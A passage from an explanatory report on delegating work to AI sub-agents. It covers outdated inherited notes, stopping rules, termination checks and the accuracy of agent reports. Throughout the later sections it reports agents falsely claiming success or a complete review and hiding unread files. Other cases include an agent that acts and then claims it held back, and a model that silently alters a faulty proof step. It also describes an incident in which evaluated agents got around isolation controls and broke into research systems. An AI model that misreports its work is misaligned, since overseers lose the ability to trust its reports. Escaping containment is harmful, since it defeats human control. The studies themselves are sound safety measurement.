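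### Outdated conclusions in a full copy

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when a sub-agent also inherits a conclusion that is no longer true. In their example, a sub-agent has to say which spending category is highest. Groceries has entries of $40 and $30, for a total of $70, and Dining has entries of $50, $25 and $40, for a total of $115. Groceries was ahead before the later Dining entries arrived, so a main agent that kept notes as it went could have written "Groceries is highest" and corrected it afterwards.

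The experiment compares three ways to start the sub-agent:

| Start | What the sub-agent receives |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh start | The list of transactions |
| Curated handoff | The transactions and the correct note |
| Full copy | The transactions, the correct note and 1 to 32 copies of the outdated note |

The sub-agent always has the transactions, so it can work out the answer from them. If it chooses Groceries more often when given the full copy, it is relying on the outdated note.

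Let *A* be the share of correct answers under each start. The reuse benefit *B* is what the sub-agent gains from the correct note, and the stale penalty *P* is what it loses when the outdated copies are added:

*B* = *A*(curated) − *A*(fresh)

*P* = *A*(curated) − *A*(full)

Subtracting the second from the first cancels *A*(curated) and leaves the net effect of a full copy compared with a fresh start:

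*A*(full) − *A*(fresh) = *B* − *P*

Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, got 66% right from a fresh start, 97% with the curated handoff, and 47% with the full copy and 32 outdated notes. Its reuse benefit was therefore 0.31 and its stale penalty 0.50, for a net effect of −0.19 compared with having no notes.

| Qwen3 model | Fresh start | Reuse benefit | Stale penalty | Net effect of a full copy |
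| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 4B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.03 | +0.15 |
| 8B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.02 | +0.13 |

The "danger band" in the title is the range of ability in which a full copy does more harm than good. The smallest model falls outside this range only because the copy's benefit and penalty cancel out, and the model still followed the outdated note 45% of the time.

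Thirty-two copies of one wrong note is a lot, and with a single copy the full context improved the 1.7B model's accuracy by 24 points. A single outdated note did more harm when it came from a real main agent. Hu and Ramachandran had each model add up an incomplete list, write down its running totals, and then correct them when the missing entry arrived. One copy of the outdated totals lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 17 points compared with a fresh start. A brief mention of the old conclusion, without the totals, did no measurable harm. The model seems to have relied on the outdated note mainly when it looked like finished work.

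### Why the larger models resisted

The 4B and 8B models may have resisted the outdated note by adding up the transactions again. To test this, Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and kept the transactions and 32 copies of the outdated one. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 85% to 10%, and the 8B model's from 84% to 6%. Both chose the outdated answer at least 90% of the time.

So the larger models had mostly not been redoing the calculation. When they had both notes, they could compare them and choose the one that the transactions supported. When they had only one, they accepted its conclusion, even though the evidence against it was in the same context.

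In real systems, a sub-agent can easily receive a conclusion without its correction, for example if the main agent starts it before learning of the mistake. *When Child Inherits* (2026) studies sub-agents that inherit all, some or none of the main agent's memory. According to Hu and Ramachandran, it identifies real frameworks in which corrections don't reach sub-agents that are already running. Sub-agents that run for a long time are presumably at more risk, since more can change after they start.

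Shortening the context can have the same effect if it keeps the early conclusion but drops the correction. Codex's partial handoff leaves out the supporting evidence, which could also make such a mistake harder to notice.

These experiments used small open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and much stronger models may check their notes more carefully. On two sets of ordinary research questions, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, no model did worse with a full copy than with a fresh start. On the synthetic tasks, the harm to the 1.7B model disappeared when the outdated notes came first instead of last.

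Stronger models aren't fully protected, however. Llama-3.1-8B was robust on counting tasks, but the full copy lowered its accuracy by 14 points on a harder version of the spending task. Letting the 1.7B Qwen model reason before answering didn't help.

### A fresh start can carry the same mistake

A fresh start keeps out the main agent's old notes, but the brief still contains whatever the main agent believes. GPT-5's sub-agent for *The Night We Met* started with an empty context and still inherited the idea that this was a song. The accuracy figures in *Lost in Delegation* fit this pattern. They are averages over four models and four kinds of question, split by whether the answers were available before the models' training data ended:

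| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Main agent must delegate every question | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Main agent may delegate or answer itself | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Compulsory delegation didn't lower scores on average for older facts, but it lowered them by 9 points for newer ones, although both set-ups could search the same web. The reasons include false descriptions in the briefs, failed searches and repeated requests, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Letting the main agent decide when to delegate didn't help, partly because it answered about a fifth of the questions from memory.

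Passing on the user's original words, which never mentioned a song, might prevent some of these mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a related study, MasDrift, in which referring each call back to the original request reduced unauthorised actions. A sub-agent that doesn't know a task's purpose may also be unable to judge whether it should do the task. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) examine this risk in *Delegated Misalignment*.

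### Comparing the three starts

Hu and Ramachandran's sub-agents got 71.5% right from a fresh start, 73.7% with a full copy that included 32 outdated notes, and 94.8% with a curated handoff, averaged over the four Qwen3 models in the table. The curated handoff also beat the full copy by about 10 points on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA.

But the experimenters knew the right answer when they built this handoff, so they could include the correct conclusion and leave out the outdated one. A real main agent has to decide which of its conclusions still hold, and it may be wrong about the one that matters. Hu and Ramachandran therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what curation can achieve.

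*AOrchestra* gives a more realistic comparison because its main agent chose what to pass on. The researchers tested the three starts on 50 GAIA questions and reported 86% accuracy for a fresh start, 84% for a full copy and 96% for the main agent's own selection. Their breakdown by difficulty doesn't quite match these averages, as it works out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The main agent's selection did best by either count, but a lead of four or five questions could easily be luck.

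The researchers reported that the fresh sub-agents lacked details from earlier steps, while the full copies often brought in irrelevant material. Each simple policy seems to have failed for the reason its critics give, which supports both sides of the argument about shared context.

Hu and Ramachandran tested a way to avoid curation, giving a fresh start to models with lower measured accuracy and a full copy to those with higher accuracy. Compared with always using a full copy, this rule scored 5 points higher on the synthetic tasks but 5 points lower on MuSiQue. More elaborate versions of the rule didn't transfer to new data either.

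The task's purpose is probably a better guide. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a fresh sub-agent for independent judgement and a fork for continuing the current reasoning elsewhere. Cognition's results with reviewers and advisers fit this advice.

Most side tasks need something in between. For the payments search, a good handoff would add the user's own remark about the mobile app to the fuller brief. It would leave out the early note that only the website used the library, or include it with the correction. SearchSwarm's brief has a similar aim, since it separates hypotheses from confirmed facts. But Hu and Ramachandran didn't test whether labelling a conclusion as uncertain stops a sub-agent from relying on it.

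Curation still fails if the main agent has overlooked the remark, and this is the best argument for a full copy. A compromise would be to write a short brief and let the sub-agent look up the original conversation and specifications when something is unclear. The specification file that Srivastava and colleagues plan to add would do this for field names. The compromise would work less well for the mobile app, because a sub-agent that sees nothing unclear in the word "anything" has no reason to look.

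## Whether a sub-agent can judge when to stop

The payments sub-agent stopped after searching one repository because it had an answer and its brief didn't require it to keep looking. About one in eight of the failures counted in MAST involved an agent that didn't recognize when its task should end. A developer can let the model decide when to stop, train it to decide better, or have software decide. The right choice depends partly on how the task ends, since it is much easier to detect that a budget has been spent than that a search has been sufficient.

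### Five ways a task can end

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends that any task an agent repeats until it reaches a goal should have named end states, and that an error or a spent budget should never count as success. Macedo's list is success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. For sub-agents it makes sense to treat "nothing to do" as a kind of success and to add tasks that turn out to be impossible. The payments search could then end in five ways:

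| Ending | In the payments search | What the main agent could do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal verified | Searches of both repositories finished without errors | Use the result |
| Impossible | The company has lost the source code of an old version of the app | Change the question |
| Blocked | The sub-agent has no permission to read the app's repository | Get permission and restart the search |
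| No progress | Several versions of the same search keep returning the same results | Try another method |
| Budget spent | The sub-agent has used its 30 tool calls and half the app is unsearched | Decide whether the rest is worth paying for |

The next step differs in every row, so the main agent needs to know which ending occurred, and "No uses found" could describe any of the endings.

The instruction "Be thorough" doesn't specify any of these endings. It implies a lot of effort but doesn't define what the sub-agent must cover before stopping, or what it should do if it can't get into a repository. An agent that ran three searches and an agent that ran three hundred could both reasonably claim to have been thorough. The fuller brief suggested earlier specifies two of the five endings: a verified goal and a spent budget.

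Macedo also read 50 specifications for repeating tasks in a public catalogue, and found that 74% named their end states and 66% set a goal that could be checked without relying on a model's opinion. In Macedo's own example, a task that writes software tests succeeds when the tests cover a whole directory, stalls after two rounds without improvement, and is exhausted when it reaches a turn limit. The paper doesn't measure whether tasks with named end states go better, so the reason to name them is practical, because it makes the result easier to act on.

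### How well models recognise a task they should abandon

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when something is wrong with a task. They used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes the second wrong to carry out, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. On the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without first taking the action.

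A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. Stronger models have come out since, but they may not be better at holding back. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it even as they got better at acting.

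The failures were of several kinds:

| What the agent did when it should have held back | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Refused or asked for clarification, without acting | 59.9% |
| Went ahead as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The silent stops in the third row do no direct harm, and a user who is watching might notice them. They are a bigger problem when they happen in a sub-agent, because the main agent may mistake a blocked task for a finished one.

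On some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after work had begun. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the sign in a tool's output but carried on, so better searching wouldn't have prevented these failures.

Agents that carry on also waste money. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks they could not complete with the tools available, and reported that continuing used 2 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

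Persistence can do serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one cause was that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some continued for days after they had found the answer.

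It is unclear whether the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and OpenAI says that some may have no known solution, but it doesn't show that any are impossible. The agents were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so a missing stop condition was only part of the problem. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

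### Turn limits, budgets and no-progress checks

The simplest way to make a sub-agent stop is to count something, such as turns, and end the run when the count reaches a limit. The harness enforces the limit whatever the model decides, and whether or not the work is done. With a cap of 50 turns, one sub-agent might finish at turn 12 and use the other 38 to recheck its answer, while another might be one search away from finishing when the harness stops it.

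| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | An agent that keeps taking steps | A single step that takes hours or returns a huge file |
| Time | A tool that hangs | Heavy spending within the time allowed |
| Tokens or money | Expensive runs | A stalled tool that costs nothing while it waits |
| No progress | Repeated steps with the same result | Repetition in different words |

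A developer can combine all four with fairly little effort. The harness should also reserve enough of the budget for the sub-agent to write its report, since otherwise the main agent may get nothing back. It should add the reason for stopping to the report, because a sub-agent that has run out of turns may write a confident summary of what it found and leave out that it never reached the second repository.

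Limits on individual agents multiply when agents start other agents. If a main agent may take 20 turns and start one 50-turn sub-agent in each, the job can use 1,000 sub-agent turns without breaking either limit. Macedo recommends an explicit ceiling on nested work for this reason.

No-progress checks come closest to judging the work, but someone has to define progress. A simple check stops the agent when, say, three recent tool calls are identical, but it will miss an agent that keeps rephrasing the same query. A check that looks for new findings can stop the agent too early. If an agent is searching ten repositories for leftover uses of a payments library and the first nine contain none, the check could end the search before the tenth. For a task like this, progress has to mean new places searched, and the harness can count those only if it has a list of places to search.

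### Agent software without a working limit

Most agent frameworks already offer limits on turns or repetitions, but developers don't always use them correctly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects written in Python for loops that could run forever. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it, and works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for eight different frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages, limits and exits.
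2. It draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including links that the framework creates behind the scenes, such as one agent handing over to another.
3. It finds the cycles in the graph and keeps those that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the agent's stored messages.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

A loop doesn't pass the last step if its only exit is when the model stops asking for tools. The model then decides how long the loop runs, and IAL-Scan doesn't count that as a limit.

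The code analysis produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. They fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
| --- | --- |
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
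| Feedback through agent runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 |

In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returned an empty answer, the code added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again. The code set no limit on attempts, and every attempt made the stored conversation longer. In another project, a planning program asked a model for a plan, discarded any plan it couldn't read, and asked again, also without limit.

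All 68 cases lacked a strong limit on the repeated path. In 28 of them, tool results controlled the retries, and in 26 the model's output determined when to stop (a case can have several causes). Hou and colleagues also point out that a limit can be in the wrong place. Suppose a harness gives each sub-agent 50 turns, and the main program starts a new sub-agent whenever an evaluator rejects the report. If the evaluator never approves a report, every sub-agent stays within its limit but the job never ends. Volt's guard against endless delegation wouldn't prevent this either, because the sub-agents run one after another and don't form a deeper chain.

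Only 0.7% of the projects searched were affected, which is encouraging, but the true share is probably higher. Reviewers found seven more cases when they checked alerts from two other detection methods, and IAL-Scan covers only loops that are visible in the code. An agent that reaches its turn limit after 200 pointless searches wouldn't be counted. The researchers also didn't measure how often the loops failed to stop in practice. The study is good evidence that developers sometimes accidentally let stopping depend on a model or a tool, but weaker evidence about how much harm this does.

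### Training a model to recognise when it has enough

A limit can stop a search before it is finished or let it continue afterwards, so it would help if the model could recognize when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to do this. One of their two test areas was medical diagnosis, where an agent questions a simulated patient and decides after each answer whether to ask another question or stop. A separate model then gives the diagnosis.

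They write the goal as choosing a policy π, meaning a rule for when to stop, that maximises

E[ Σ from *t* = 1 to *T* of γ^*t* · 1{*a*(*t*) = stop} · *r*(*x*, *y*(*t*)) ]

Here *x* is the problem, *y*(*t*) is the answer given after step *t*, and *r* is the quality of that answer. The term 1{*a*(*t*) = stop} equals 1 at the step where the model stops and 0 at all others, so the sum counts only the answer the model actually gives. E is the average over many problems. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1, and multiplying by it at every step makes a late answer worth less than an equally good early one.

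Asking one more question and then stopping is therefore worthwhile only if γ · *r*(*t* + 1) is greater than *r*(*t*). If γ is 0.9 and the chance of a correct diagnosis is now 60%, the next answer has to raise it above about 67%. This is difficult to judge because the model has to estimate the value of an answer it hasn't received yet.

The training doesn't calculate this formula. It uses examples that stop where success is high and continue where it is low:

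1. The researchers collected simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer, they had a model attempt the diagnosis 50 times and recorded how often it was right.
2. They looked for a single answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that moment "stop".
3. They replaced the last question with a different one, repeating this until the success rate was below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
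4. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations, explanations and labels.

The paired conversations are equally long and differ only in the last question and answer, so a model can't learn to stop based on length alone. This precaution seems to have mattered, because a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as conversations got longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model rarely stopped.

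With the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than either of these or asking a fixed number of questions with the same average length. On skin conditions, which were not in the training, its advantage was smaller, but the other two models did worse than asking a fixed number of questions. In competition mathematics, the second test area, CaRT gave more correct answers with less reasoning.

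The trained model still made the right decision only 66.3% of the time on 102 test conversations, half with enough information for a diagnosis and half without. The untrained model scored 56.7%, and guessing would give 50%. A version trained without the written explanations scored 84.9%, but Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that it was fitted too closely to one kind of conversation. They found some signs that the explanations help a model generalise, but the test was small.

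CaRT would be difficult to apply to the payments search. The training needs a known correct answer and a way to measure the chance of success at every step. In diagnosis, that chance rises when the patient mentions an important symptom. But a sub-agent searching for something that usually isn't there can be right without looking. If most retired libraries are unused, answering "nothing uses it" immediately would earn a high reward, and the training would encourage the sub-agent to answer without searching. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on the evidence as well as the answer.

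### Making an agent show that it has finished

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes Evidence-Carrying Termination, a method in which the agent can propose to stop, but fixed code checks the evidence and decides whether the task counts as complete.

The first is a contract, *R*, which lists the answers the task requires, the people, places or dates they must cover, how much evidence each one needs and which calculations the agent may use. The agent can't write or change the contract during the run.

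The evidence comes from a log, *E*, which holds a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records what the agent requested, what came back, whether the call succeeded and what it covered. The log has a digest, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the log afterwards, the digest no longer matches.

When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits a certificate, *C*. For every required answer, this gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from one to the other. The code then computes

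*V*(*C*, *E*, *R*) ∈ {complete, continue}

The checking code first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this log, and that no required answer is missing. For each answer, it checks that the receipts exist, that the calls succeeded and that they cover the right things. Finally, it repeats the calculation and compares the results. If any check fails or the code hits an error, it returns "continue" with the reason.

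Liu tested the method on questions about generated data, but a version of the payments search shows how it works. Suppose the contract requires a count of the remaining uses of the old library, found by adding the results of one successful search of the website's repository and one of the mobile app's. The website has none and the app has three.

| What the sub-agent submits | Decision | Reason |
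| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 uses, citing only the website search | Continue | No evidence about the app |
| 0 uses, citing both searches, although the app search failed | Continue | One receipt records an error |
| 2 uses, citing two successful searches | Continue | The results add up to 3 |
| 3 uses, citing two successful searches | Complete | All checks pass |

The first row is the mistake from the original example. The sub-agent would have learned from the rejection that it still had to search the app.

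### False stops and missed stops

Liu's first experiment used 36 tasks that were not used to develop the method, each in one correct version and eight faulty ones. The faults included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong subject, a reference to a receipt that didn't exist and a number changed after the agent retrieved it. Evidence-Carrying Termination accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones.

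The main comparison, a stopping check based on the code of an existing agent project, accepted 252 of the 288 faulty versions. This overstates the contrast, because the check decided every case with simple shortcuts and never used a model. A model that read the full record was a stronger comparison. It accepted 56 of the faulty versions, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 correct ones.

The perfect score isn't very surprising either, since Liu designed the faults around the obligations that the code checks. Much like Muruaga's 99 scenarios, the score confirms that the program works as intended but doesn't measure how it would handle unexpected mistakes.

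The second experiment is more informative because agents could respond to a rejection and keep working. Each new task started once with all the necessary evidence and once with some of it missing but obtainable. A false stop means declaring an incomplete task finished, and a missed stop means failing to accept a complete one.

| How the system decides to stop | False stops (of 66) | Missed stops (of 66) | Completed with evidence (of 132) |
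| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing check | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Existing check with one attempt at recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

So the method removed the false stops without reducing the number of completed tasks. In a small test of 18 runs with three kinds of fault that weren't in the first experiment, it also made no false stops, while the existing check with recovery made 6.

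An agent may still fail to finish the job after a false stop is rejected. Judging from the totals, Evidence-Carrying Termination completed 31 of the 66 runs that started with evidence missing and left 35 without an accepted answer. The existing check with recovery completed 26 and wrongly marked the other 40 as finished. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving tasks unfinished instead of falsely claiming they were done. This still helps a main agent, which can try again if it knows that something is missing.

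The extra work was small in absolute terms. Compared with the existing check and its recovery attempt, each run took 0.9 more decision turns and about 4,650 more tokens, which cost roughly a quarter of a cent. But the agents had only four decisions and three additional tool calls, and repeated rejections could cost more in longer tasks.

### What the certificate can't establish

The guarantee depends on the contract. If the main agent forgets the mobile app and writes a contract that covers only the website, a certificate that reports zero uses will pass every check. Contract-first decomposition has the same weakness.

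It also depends on the software that writes the receipts. The digest shows whether a log has changed since the agent cited it, but not whether the log was accurate when it was written. A search tool that silently skips some files would leave a valid receipt for an incomplete search. If two valid receipts contradict each other, the code has no general way to determine which is correct.

The method permits only simple calculations, such as sums, differences, rankings and comparisons over time. These can support a claim like "the app contains three uses", but not a judgement about which design will be easier to maintain. It is also uncertain how well the method would handle ordinary work, because Liu's tasks were all synthetic, the agents used a single model set-up, and the main results of the second experiment cover only 22 of the tasks.

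"Continue" doesn't mean that continuing will help because, as Liu notes, a failed check doesn't show whether the agent can still recover. The contract can allow an answer of "no data" when every relevant record is empty, but this covers only one kind of impossible task, and only if whoever wrote the contract anticipated it. Otherwise, an agent with an impossible task would keep failing checks until it ran out of budget, so the method needs a separate limit.

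Even without a contract, a harness can detect some of the other endings, such as a refused permission, a crashed tool or a spent budget, and report them whatever the sub-agent writes. Contradictory evidence is harder to detect, because somebody has to understand the records to see that they conflict. It was also the hardest category for the models in *AgentAbstain*, which handled an average of 28% of those pairs correctly, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. A sub-agent that finds two conflicting records should therefore probably return both to the main agent instead of choosing one.

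## How often reports are wrong, and whether the main agent notices

Few systems require a certificate like the one Liu describes. In most, the main agent gets a few paragraphs of prose and has to decide whether to believe them. How much it should check depends on how often such reports are wrong and whether it would notice. Most measurements come from agents that report to a user or a benchmark. Sub-agents are the same kind of model writing the same kind of text, so the findings probably apply to them too, though the exact rates may differ.

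### Failures that agents report as successes

A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the files, database or other system shows it is not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains none. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in two sets of published runs.

The first set comes from tau2-bench, where agents do customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final database with the state the task required. In 9,876 runs by eight families of models, the agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting "successfully" as a claim of success and "I'm unable" as an admission of failure. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. By this count,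 the agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%) and admitted failure in 753. The other 361 were unclear.

The second set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Advani left out runs that recorded no status, as well as two of the four agent designs, which write "success" every time they finish. The other two designs recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the status was "success". This figure covers only those two designs, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old models now.

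The share of failures that are reported as successes depends heavily on the model. On tau2-bench it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and on AppWorld from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it mostly explained why the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

All of these are shares of failures. A main agent needs to know something else, namely how often a claim of success is false. If *s* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, then

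share of success claims that are false = (1 − *s*) · *f* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) · *f*)

assuming that every successful run ends with a claim of success. On tau2-bench, *s* was 0.825 and *f* was 0.356, so about 7% of the claims were false. If the agents had succeeded only half the time, with the same *f*, the figure would have been 26%. A claim of success is therefore worth less on harder tasks. Agents on AppWorld did admit failure more often as tasks got harder (*f* fell from 88% at the easiest level to 70% at the hardest), but not by nearly enough to cancel this effect.

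In the telecoms domain of tau2-bench, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer can also check the system's state, which may prevent a false claim or expose it before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one such domain. If it's right, developers should let the main agent directly check whatever the sub-agent was supposed to change.

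### Why model judges missed them

A main agent could ask another model to read the sub-agent's full record. Advani tested this with five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and several prompts. Some prompts included a checklist, and others left out the agent's last message or everything it had written.

The score was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. No combination scored above 0.64. Sonnet 4.5 did no better when it also had the full specification of the task, which the agent never saw.

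Advani's explanation is that judges rely on tone. Among failed runs, they rated those with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Tone also can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

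On AppWorld the judges saw only the list of commands the agent had sent, and the best scored 0.54. Advani thinks they mistook a long list of commands for finished work, even when the agent had only read data. But the test contained only failed runs, so a judge that marked them all correctly would have scored 0.5. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well judges separate good work from bad.

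A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and phrases, and Advani trained it on labelled examples. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged were fine, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones. It recognises runs that resemble earlier false successes and does not check the database.

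### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Many side tasks, like the payments search, change nothing and produce only a report. There is no final state to check the report against, but we can still check whether the agent did the work it describes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, which included auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each task had at least 100 files, all of which fit in the models' contexts.

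The researchers counted a file as read if a line found only in that file appeared in the output of any tool the agent or its sub-agents used. This is lenient, since a single line is enough for the whole file to count. A separate model then compared the agent's final message and written report with the list of unread files.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The last three columns below are shares of those incomplete reviews:

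| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
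| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

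Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if it either claims to be complete or doesn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The prompts had asked the agents to report how they scoped the review, so the agents had a reason to mention the gap. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but two-thirds of its incomplete reviews didn't mention the gap, so it matters to count both kinds of misleading review.

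The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (77%), but their readers would know to look again.

These rates shouldn't be applied to small, everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Claude's results worse. Newer models may report on their own work more accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completion than from Anthropic's previous models, but describes its automated audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as relatively thin.

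### Whether delegation makes reports more honest

In these runs the agents could choose whether to use sub-agents, and two of the Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, often did. When these two models left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed it was complete in 24 of the 43 cases that involved sub-agents (56%) and 63 of the 85 that didn't (74%).

This doesn't show that delegation reduces overclaiming. The agents decided when to delegate, and they did it more on some tasks than on others. Overclaiming also varied a lot between tasks, so the tasks could explain the difference. The comparison leaves out reviews with no mention of the gap.

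Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with six models. In 600 runs the agent had to use sub-agents, and in another 600 it wasn't allowed to.

| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
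| Incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

(The last row is calculated from the reported counts.) Delegation led to more complete reviews, and so to fewer misleading ones overall. But the agent disclosed the gap in only 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews with sub-agents, compared with 66 of the 342 without them. Explicit false claims became less common among incomplete reviews mainly because the agent more often said nothing about the gap.

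We can't firmly conclude that delegating makes an agent less candid, because agents that delegated presumably finished the easier reviews, and the ones left over may be those where a gap is hardest to notice. Delegating could still plausibly have this effect, since a main agent has to rely on its sub-agents to mention the files they skipped, while an agent that does the reading itself has a record of which files it opened.

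### Careful work can still produce a wrong report

An agent can also open the right file and misreport it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suspect that the model was recalling the usual version of the argument instead of checking the one on the page.

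In another case, agents checked their work and still reported the result wrongly. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of computer faults for agents to repair, includes a stress test in which an outside process recreated a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Eleven of 17 agents reported that they had fixed it, each after running a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly.

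Training agents to be more honest wouldn't have helped those eleven, because they truthfully reported a passing test. A main agent that read their full records would have seen the same pass, so it would have had to run the test again later to notice the problem.

### How one error travels through a system

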